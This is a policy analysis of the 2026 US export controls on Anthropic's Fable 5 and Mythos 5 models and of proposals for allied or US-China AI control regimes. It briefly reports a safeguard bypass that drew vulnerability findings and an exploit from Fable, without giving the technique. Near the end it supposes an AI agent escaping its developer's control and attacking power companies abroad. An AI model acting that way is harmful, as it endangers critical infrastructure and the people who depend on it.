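Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, whether inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including American users.

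Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how serious the problem was. The administration said Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to the concerns. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and later reported that several less capable models could reproduce the results. The company had an obvious interest in that finding, but the government did not publish its own evidence.

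On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It exempted the organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic described the first recipients as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

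The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new safeguard that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. The company had also promised the government earlier access to important new models, faster warnings about misuse, and computing power for joint research. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

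The controls therefore ended through negotiation, and other developers could not learn from the outcome what they would have to do in the same position. Two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress had sought this information in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter of 18 June asking Lutnick what criteria he would use to restore access and who would decide.

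### Was using a model an export?

The June order was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for something the public rules do not already cover. The department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking machines to particular Chinese buyers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains, and public rules have often followed. The June letter was much broader than any earlier one.

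Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick named China and Russia.

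The lawyers found this new in several ways. The department had previously tried to control model weights, in the AI Diffusion Rule, but never a model itself. American law defines controlled "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, but the letter did not identify one.

The department also treated use over the internet as an export. But in 2009, 2011 and 2014, its officials had advised companies that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Cloud companies have relied on that advice since. The bill in Congress on remote access to chips suggests that many legislators thought the department lacked the power to regulate remote use as an export.

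The letter was also unusually broad. The military intelligence regulation concerns specific countries, but the letter covered every foreign person, so a hospital in Toronto and a Chinese spy agency both needed a licence. The four members of Congress asked whether the department had skipped the consultation and public notice that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies. An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's legal powers.

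The government's case has some merit. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the Commerce Department some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. The firm also offers a narrower reading, in which officials were concerned about these particular models' offensive cyber abilities and were not claiming authority over AI models in general. The department also had to use existing laws because Congress had not given it a procedure for suspending a dangerous model.

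The bigger problem for a coalition is that no ally could have copied the control. A Dutch official wanting to match the American rules on lithography machines could read the technical thresholds and draft a Dutch version, but the June letter named two products from one company and set no threshold. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could instead publish an entry in a category of the control list reserved for new technologies. Such an entry would at least give other governments a text to adopt or argue about.

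### What leaders discussed at Evian and what they agreed

The G7 summit opened in Evian on 15 June, three days after the cut-off. Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026) report in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* that several delegates raised the idea of an exemption with American officials, mainly Lutnick, on the sidelines of the opening dinner. The exemption would restore access to the most advanced American models for a limited number of "trusted partners", which one diplomat said could be countries or companies.

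If the partners were countries, Washington could ask each government to protect the models and investigate misuse in return for access, much as it exempted countries that matched its controls on Russia. If they were companies, Washington would only be keeping a list of customers, and allied governments would have no particular role. The annex to Lutnick's letter of 26 June was a customer list of this kind, although officials also called the organisations on it "trusted partners".

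On 17 June the leaders had lunch with about a dozen technology executives. Constantin (2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum for testing models. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead. The National (2026) reported that diplomats described the talks on sharing models as "delicate and evolving".

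Very little of this appeared in the agreed texts. The leaders unanimously adopted nine statements on subjects from Ukraine to cancer, but none was about access to models.

| Idea | Who put it forward | Result at the summit |
|---|---|---|
| Access for trusted partners | Several delegations | Talks only |
| A US-led coalition on AI rules | Amodei and Hassabis | Talks only |
| An international testing forum | Altman | Talks only |
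| A platform for cooperation among democracies | Macron | Announced by him, with details left to ministers |
| More work on AI risks to finance and cybersecurity | G7 leaders | Agreed in writing |

The written commitment appears in the G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), in which the leaders ask finance ministers and central bankers to keep discussing the opportunities and risks of AI. They also ask an existing group of cyber experts to share more information "as appropriate", in light of recent developments in frontier models.

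President Macron went further at his closing press conference, saying the leaders had agreed to build a platform on which democracies would set common standards and share what they learned about security (Macron, 2026, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*). He wanted to keep frontier models away from authoritarian regimes without ending cooperation between democracies. Ministers were to finalise the work in September. Macron had called the American order a "strictly nationalist" reaction, though he also thought it a "good thing" that Washington recognised the danger, WOKV reported.

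The follow-up has been slow. On 22 September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to his counterparts about setting up an AI safety organisation, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October and issued a chair's statement on AI security that mentioned a high-level expert group as an option, according to 春夏冬's *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (2026). A chair's statement commits governments to less than a joint declaration does, and a possible expert group falls far short of a right of access.

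There is no public sign that a trusted-partner scheme for G7 countries ever began, probably because it was meant as an exemption from a ban that Washington lifted less than two weeks after the summit. The nuclear suppliers also stopped meeting in the 1970s, but they had guidelines to apply in the meantime. The United States, whose order prompted the G7 talks, will take over the group's rotating presidency from France in 2027 and set their agenda.

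### The framework that allies cannot read

Meanwhile, the United States was building its own review process. An executive order of 2 June directed the national security agencies to create a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the agencies then had to design a framework through which developers could voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model was powerful enough to be covered. The order stated that nothing in the section setting out these tasks authorised mandatory licensing.

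The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House had no plans to publish it. By September, a coalition of groups from the left and right was demanding its publication. Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large developers had seen the text, while open-source developers had largely been left out.

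Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. The longer version of his argument, in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, rests partly on OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned an open launch, but on 26 June, two weeks after the order to Anthropic, it released the model only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. It released the model more widely after the administration gave a "green light" in early July.

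Later that month, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models. A White House official replied that the administration did not approve releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

Critics with different politics have reached the same conclusion. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the system as involuntary licensing in practice. But the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* describes the benchmark as a sturdier basis for reviewing models than President Biden's 2023 order. Conner himself accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model, and wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, subject to disclosure and court review.

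"Licensing" is a fair description of the pressure on developers, who saw in June what could happen to a company that declined a request. But in an ordinary licensing system, such as the one for machine exports, companies can look up the threshold that triggers a licence. AI developers outside the favoured group have no published rules to consult.

Allied governments have much the same difficulty. One of the unanswered questions Conner lists is whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute was among those that tested Fable's safeguards before its release. If the framework forbids such early access, British officials would have to judge the next model after it is in use, or rely on Washington's assessment. Even if the framework allows it, a cautious company might ask the White House before sharing a model.

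Access for foreign companies also depends on Washington. When the controls ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the US government to extend Mythos 5 to more partners at home and abroad. At the time of the summit, no European bank had the model. Suppose a Danish power company wanted to use Mythos 5 to search its control systems for flaws. The company would need a place on a list that American officials kept, and Danish officials would have no say in the decision. If the company instead needed a machine on a Wassenaar list, it could look up the entry and its supplier could apply for a licence.

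Secrecy alone would not prevent coordination. The United States shares classified material with close allies, and CoCom's industrial list was secret too. But CoCom's members negotiated that list together, and each of them could veto changes. An allied government invited to apply the American benchmark would be adopting a standard it did not help write.

### Whether the testing institutes could set common thresholds

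The government institutes that test advanced models are the obvious candidates to write a shared standard. In November 2024 they formed an international network with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU. The network's technical staff could agree on measurable criteria for models, as Wassenaar's experts do for lasers, and national laws could then refer to those criteria.

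The institutes already do some of the necessary work. The American one, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Anthropic's old and new safeguards in June. On 13 October Britain and Canada renewed a partnership between their institutes. They will share information about the risks and abilities of frontier models, work together on technical standards, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

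A threshold is harder to write for models than for machines, because a model's result depends heavily on how the tester runs the test. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing a certain cyberattack on each independent attempt. Its chance of succeeding at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40% for ten attempts and 92% for fifty. If the threshold were 50%, an institute that allowed ten attempts would clear the model and one that allowed fifty would restrict it, although both had tested the same model correctly.

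A common threshold would have to specify the score, the number of attempts, the tools the model may use and the computing budget. Testers would also have to repeat the tests whenever a developer changed the safeguards, because Fable and Mythos behaved very differently despite sharing an underlying model. The Wassenaar experience with intrusion software suggests that the first draft of a threshold would cover a good deal of legitimate security work.

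After the June episode, Anthropic began drafting a related standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, a scale for judging how serious a safeguard bypass is. It would score how much more the bypass lets a user do than existing tools allow, how many kinds of task it works for, how much effort an attack would need, and how easily others could find the technique. This would help officials tell a minor weakness from an emergency. But companies would be helping to set the standard governments use to decide whether to restrict them, so the institutes have good reason to take it over.

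The institutes could probably produce workable thresholds if their governments asked for them. They cannot make anyone apply those thresholds, since testing bodies do not normally issue licences and much of their access depends on the goodwill of developers. In a text from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, G7 ministers praised the Hiroshima reporting framework as a platform for coherent risk assessment, but the framework has no pass mark. American policy is the larger obstacle. Britain and Canada can agree on a method, but the leading models are mostly American and the US government has chosen its own classified test.

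### Open models as foreign availability

A coalition that controls access to models also has to consider what a refused user can download. A single published model can serve everyone who has the hardware to run it, so the coalition can withhold only the capabilities that its own best model has and the best published model lacks.

The June episode gives a rough measure of that difference for one task. Anthropic tested whether other models could reproduce what the Amazon researchers had got from Fable. Many less capable models could find the same software flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer that has generally published the weights of its Kimi models. Fable had also demonstrated how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. If these results are right, foreign users could get everything in the report elsewhere, despite the American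 order.

The reported bypass exposed only ordinary abilities, but this does not show that Fable and Mythos had no advantage over other models. Anthropic stated that Mythos 5 could find and exploit flaws more effectively than any other model, which would mean that nobody could download an equivalent in June. The abilities most worth controlling were the ones the bypass did not expose. The members of Congress asked the department whether open-weight models had the same capability, which is the right question to ask before imposing any such control.

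*Beyond the Binary* finds that open-weight models are rapidly closing the gap with closed ones. Suppose they reach a given ability eight months after the best closed model. Britain and the EU took about a year to adopt Wassenaar's 2025 decisions. At that speed, a control on the closed model would take effect about four months after anyone could download an equivalent. A coalition controlling models would have to agree on thresholds in advance and raise them regularly, which existing regimes have seldom managed for fast-moving technology.

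Governments have few good ways to stop developers in other countries from publishing open models. This summer, American officials suggested restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged "distillation", Tech Policy Press reported. Distillation means training a cheaper model on a better model's answers, so it can also copy capabilities from a model that is available only through a hosted service. But a ban on using Chinese models would bind law-abiding American companies while doing little to stop a criminal who had already downloaded one.

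Washington has not restricted its own open-weight developers either, since its framework reportedly exempts their models. The exemption looks backwards, because the framework's review covers models that a developer can still switch off but omits the ones that nobody can switch off. The argument for the exemption is that American restraint would achieve little by itself. An August article in Just Security argued that shutting down American open-weight work would probably not slow China and would push universities, start-ups and foreign governments towards Chinese models.

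That is a good argument against banning open models but a weaker one against testing them, because a developer can fix a fault before publication but not afterwards. Tech Policy Press makes this case for including open models in the American review. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still help if governments apply them at the right points. The chips needed to run large models are probably one of those points, since a user who can download the weights for free still has to pay for compute. Chip controls would limit how many copies of a model a hostile government could run at once, but they would do much less against someone who needed only a few.

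The G7 is at an earlier stage. CADE's *G7 ministers back AI openness* reports that the group's ministers have endorsed work on clearer terms for different kinds of open model, and a shared rule would need those definitions first. The G7 also lacks the most important supplier, China, and Macron's platform is only for democracies. Chinese developers publish some of the strongest open models, and only Beijing can restrict them. If Beijing limited foreign access to those models, as it is considering, a Western coalition would control much more than it does now without having negotiated anything.

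How badly open models undercut a coalition depends on its goal. A lead of a few months is not enough to keep an ability from a hostile state permanently, but it may be plenty if the goal is to let defenders find and repair their own weaknesses first. The official who spoke to Axios in June wanted the models locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, and thought this might take weeks.

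Such a head start helps only those allowed to use the model during that time. The Danish power company in the earlier example would eventually face attackers with an equivalent tool, even if it had never used Mythos to check its own systems. Allied governments therefore have a strong reason to want a trusted-partner scheme in place before the next cut-off. The US government also has a reason to agree to one, because American banks and companies depend on foreign networks that would otherwise not be repaired in time.

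## Proposals for a standing AI control regime, and the objections

A trusted-partner scheme would settle who may use American models during the next cut-off, but it would not cover chips or machines. Some authors want a standing regime that could cover models, chips and machines. Most of the detailed proposals date from 2022, when the allies had just coordinated controls on Russia and Russia had begun to block additions to the Wassenaar list. At Evian, two heads of AI companies also called for a US-led coalition.

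The proposals differ mainly in which states they would admit. The version that includes China is the least developed, so its column in the table is largely inferred from this year's talks between Washington and Beijing.

| | One regime of producers | Several overlapping groups | A regime that includes China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | Allied states that make chips, machines and other key technologies | Different states for each technology | The United States, China and other states with advanced AI |
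| What members control | Listed items, plus certain buyers and uses | Exports to certain countries, in tiers | Whatever both powers want to keep from others |
| How they decide | Not specified | Each group for itself | Probably by consensus |
| Who enforces | National authorities, with shared checks on buyers | National authorities, with pressure from the strongest members | Each government, over its own companies |
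| What members receive | Easier trade and exemption from most American extraterritorial rules | Looser licensing for closer partners | Warnings of incidents and some restraint by the other side |

### One regime of producers

In May 2022 Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein proposed a fifth export control regime, made up of what they called "techno-democracies", to work alongside the existing four. Members could add controls to serve an old purpose that Russia was obstructing from inside an existing regime, or to address problems outside those regimes' mandates, such as China's attempt to dominate key technologies or the sale of surveillance tools to repressive governments.

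They recommended proceeding in stages. The members would first write down what they had already agreed to do about Russia, then adopt a charter. To show that the group worked, they would align their rules on military buyers in countries under arms embargoes. More disputed controls could follow.

Later that year, CSIS proposed a similar plan for chips. Participating states would give each other advance notice of exports and work together on customs checks and verifying buyers. Advance notice would be a large change from Wassenaar, where a member can wait 60 days to report that it has approved a sale another member refused.

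Neither plan specifies how members would vote. This is a serious omission, since both start from the complaint that one member can paralyse the existing regimes.

### What allies would have to change in law

In 2022 most allied governments could block the export of an item that wasn't on the four regimes' lists only if they suspected a link to weapons of mass destruction or a breach of an arms embargo.

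Suppose a firm in such a country wants to sell vacuum pumps to a Chinese toolmaker. A licensing officer believes the toolmaker will use them in etching machines for a factory that makes AI chips. The pumps aren't on any control list, and the officer has no evidence of a weapons programme. The officer therefore has no legal ground to refuse, even if every government in the coalition wants the sale stopped.

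To join the new regime, a country would need the power to list items that none of the old regimes has listed, to require licences for exports to particular countries, and to stop unlisted items because of who will use them and for what. Its law would have to allow these controls for broader reasons, such as human rights or dependence on a hostile supplier. Wolf and Weinstein admit that it would be hard to draw the line between security and ordinary protectionism.

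Allies have since taken some steps toward such a regime. The Netherlands and Japan have adopted rules on chipmaking machines, and the EU has added entries to its control list for items whose multilateral listing Russia had blocked.

A small regime would be awkward for the EU, because the EU's common list can reflect only commitments that the member states have accepted. If only the Netherlands and Germany joined, either the other 25 would have to accept decisions on which they had no vote, or the two would have to rely on their national lists. If all 27 joined, the legal problem would mostly disappear, but the regime would no longer be small.

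The United States does not need a new law to take part. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 supports joining multilateral arrangements and allows controls beyond the regimes' lists.

### Several overlapping groups

Ford proposes "sub-regimes", small groups of like-minded states that would supplement the existing regimes. For chips, he suggests a group of the United States, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Taiwan and Britain. Groups for other technologies could have different members. He would leave the nuclear, chemical and biological regimes in place.

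Each group would apply the destination-based controls he favors, treating rival powers strictly, friends leniently, and everyone else according to how far they cooperated. He prefers these controls for two reasons. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" aims to let its armed forces use civilian technology freely, so selling to a civilian buyer gives little assurance that the technology will stay out of military hands. And states such as Iran and North Korea have learned to buy parts that fall just below the listed thresholds and assemble them after delivery.

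States outside a group could still help it. Ford notes that eleven governments, including Sweden, Singapore and India, agreed during the Cold War to track goods that CoCom controlled and to help enforce its restrictions. The help was imperfect, since Soviet buyers got goods through some of those countries.

This design requires the least change because allies already coordinate in much this way, through an understanding on chipmaking machines, matching controls on quantum computers, and Pax Silica. A dispute in one group need not stop the others. But Wolf and Weinstein warned that scattered efforts would burden companies with inconsistent rules. Tiers also cause resentment if one country assigns them, as Washington found with the AI Diffusion Rule.

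### The talks with China

Before this year, the US and China had last held official AI talks in May 2024, according to Xiao (2026) in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing this May to start a new dialogue. Chen (2026) reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that the Treasury Secretary would lead the American side. According to Roytburg (2026) in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, the first session took place shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails.

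Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the Washington summit produced no formal AI agreement. But on 25 September the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a continuing dialogue, with another session due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

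Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US and China should each be able to promptly warn the other about a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of 17 November, public statements did not explain who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert. Two days later, the presidents met in Shenzhen and agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but not how to define it.

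So far this is only the start of a regular procedure, with no list and no rule that anyone could break. The channel could still be useful. Suppose a Chinese company loses control of an AI agent, which starts attacking power companies abroad. A quick message from Beijing could help American officials stop the agent, and might keep them from mistaking the incident for an attack by the Chinese state.

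The U.S.-China AI dialogue may not survive a wider quarrel. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China seemed to treat such talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like past climate talks, while American officials concentrated on security risks. If Beijing still sees them that way, it may suspend them over an unrelated dispute.

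### China's own organisation

China has also founded WAICO, the AI organisation that Washington considered telling its partners to avoid. It is based on a written agreement that members must approve domestically. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai and meant to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. In November, China became the first of the 38 founding members to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

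WAICO therefore has the formal basis that every export control regime lacks, but it does not appear to control anything. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of former Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as aligning technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. The last of these would make it hard for WAICO to restrict the publication of dangerous model weights.

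Members may value it more for what China offers them. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years.

A control regime that included both powers would more plausibly grow out of talks between them, with other states joining later. It could start with things neither power wants a third party to have, such as a stolen model that could help a terrorist group make a biological weapon. Each government would have to police its own developers, since neither would readily admit the other's inspectors.

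### A new chip, ninety days and one objection

Suppose a company announces a processor that falls just outside every current threshold, as Nvidia's slowed-down chip did in 2022. Most members of a regime want to add it to the control list before it ships in 90 days, but one member, whose factories would make part of it, objects.

If a regime of producers copied Wassenaar's consensus rule, the proposal would fail at once. The members could instead let a listing pass despite a single objection. In the simple voting model applied earlier to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, if each of six members has a 10% chance of objecting, 53% of proposals pass by consensus and 89% pass if one objection is allowed.

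The members would then have to change their laws. Washington can act within days by sending a company a letter. Britain's latest regulations took effect 28 days after the government laid them before Parliament. The EU held its latest update for two months so that the Council and the European Parliament could object. If experts drafted the entry in 20 days and governments voted within another 10, the EU's waiting period would use up the remaining 60 days.

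This is barely possible in theory and much faster than anything the allies have managed. A better solution would be a law in each country that let a minister require a licence immediately, for perhaps six months, while the normal procedure was completed.

Even if the other members could outvote an objecting government, nobody could make it apply the rule. The listing would still be mostly effective if that government's country made only 5% of the world's supply and could not expand production. But it would achieve very little without the cooperation of a country that is almost the only supplier, such as Taiwan, which would therefore keep an effective veto under any voting rule. The other members could respond by withholding the regime's trade benefits, or Washington could use the foreign direct product rule, though that has caused resentment before.

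Overlapping groups would avoid the vote because the willing states could go ahead, but delay would still be a problem. After the American rules of October 2022, Japan took nine months to control exports of its chipmaking machines and the Netherlands took eleven. Ford's destination-based approach could avoid this delay. If members already required a licence for all processors bound for a particular country, they would not need to list a new one. However, officials would have to review many harmless sales.

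If China were the objecting member and the purpose were to keep the chip from Chinese companies, negotiation would be pointless. Even if both powers wanted to deny a chip to someone else, they would be unlikely to agree by the deadline, since they took about four months after the May summit to hold their first AI meeting. They could at least use the incident channel to send a warning before the deadline.

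### Objections and replies

According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators widely argue that more controls will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Controls probably do increase demand for Chinese substitutes, but China wanted its own chip industry even when it had easy access to foreign equipment. CSIS reports that when China launched a national chip project in the 1990s, Japanese, Dutch and German firms quickly sold it sensitive machines while American officials were still debating their own companies' applications.

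That episode also supports matching controls. So does a 2022 remark by the head of ASML that Chinese customers could find alternatives to some American tools in Japan, the Netherlands and elsewhere. In *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, Chen and Tozzi (2026) likewise argue that Washington should persuade its partners to join it in controlling chipmaking machines.

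Another objection is that control lists lag behind technology. Even a single government can be slow to set controls. In 2018 the US Bureau of Industry and Security identified 14 areas of advanced technology for possible controls, and four years later CSIS complained that the exact requirements were still unsettled. Lists can also become too strict as technology improves. If the best chips double in speed every two years, a threshold set at today's top speed will be only a quarter of the top speed in four years, and may cover ordinary products.

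Ford suggests writing rules about behaviour or effects where possible, because these age more slowly than technical figures. This might suit AI models, which governments could judge by what they help a user do, but it suits customs officers less well because they need something they can measure. García-Herrero (2026), in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI*, argues that governments can separate hardware but that software crosses borders too easily to be fully separated. If so, faster listing would help much more with chips than with models.

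Allies also have reason to doubt that the United States will maintain its own controls, since it approved H200 sales to China. The law adds to the problem because most allies need new powers to tighten their controls, while the American executive already has broad powers to tighten or loosen its own. A charter could require the United States to consult the other members before relaxing a shared control, but a President could ignore that requirement if it were only an informal promise. A limit passed by Congress, such as the proposed ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China, would be more convincing.

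Excluded states may see any producers' regime as a cartel. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, speaking in Shanghai the day after WAICO's founding, said AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). The same complaint is central to China's diplomacy. In a position paper it took to the UN in July, which Stanciuc quotes, China says all countries have the right to choose their own path in digital technology.

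The regime could reply that its controls leave most countries free to buy most chips. This would be more persuasive if the regime published its criteria and gave easier access to any state that applied its rules, even one without a vote. It should not expect loyalty in return, since Shkurti Özdemir (2026) argues in *WAICO confronts Pax Silica* that states are trying to manage their dependence on both sides rather than choose one. Kazakhstan's membership of both WAICO and Pax Silica supports her argument.

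### Holding back a rival or containing a shared danger

These designs depend on a choice about the regime's purpose. If the aim is to hold back China, the regime has to exclude it, because members need to discuss which Chinese companies they suspect and which sales they have refused. But a regime meant to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, or to prevent accidents, needs China as a member, because many of the models and developers are Chinese. Chinese customs officers have little reason to help stop smuggled chips from reaching Chinese companies, but they might help stop a stolen model from reaching a terrorist group.

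Governments can compete and cooperate with the same rival through separate bodies. From 1975 to 1994, the United States belonged both to CoCom, which was aimed at the Soviet bloc, and to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which the Soviet Union had helped to found. Xiao similarly argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. The latest American chip rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen summit, and the presidents still agreed on guardrails. That is mildly encouraging, though an agreement with no published content is easy to make.

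The nuclear precedent makes controlling AI look easier than it is. Both superpowers already had nuclear weapons, so neither gave up much by keeping them from other states. In AI, each power wants more advanced systems for itself and fears that the other will get them first. They could probably agree to keep certain models from terrorists, but agreeing to limit what they build themselves would be much harder, because each would suspect the other of cheating.

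In 2025 the United States suspended an export control in return for Chinese concessions on rare earths. Even if separate bodies handled export controls and safety, it could still offer to relax chip controls in return for Chinese promises on safety. That bargain might be a good one, but the Dutch and Japanese governments, which put their own controls into law at Washington's request, would have no part in negotiating it.
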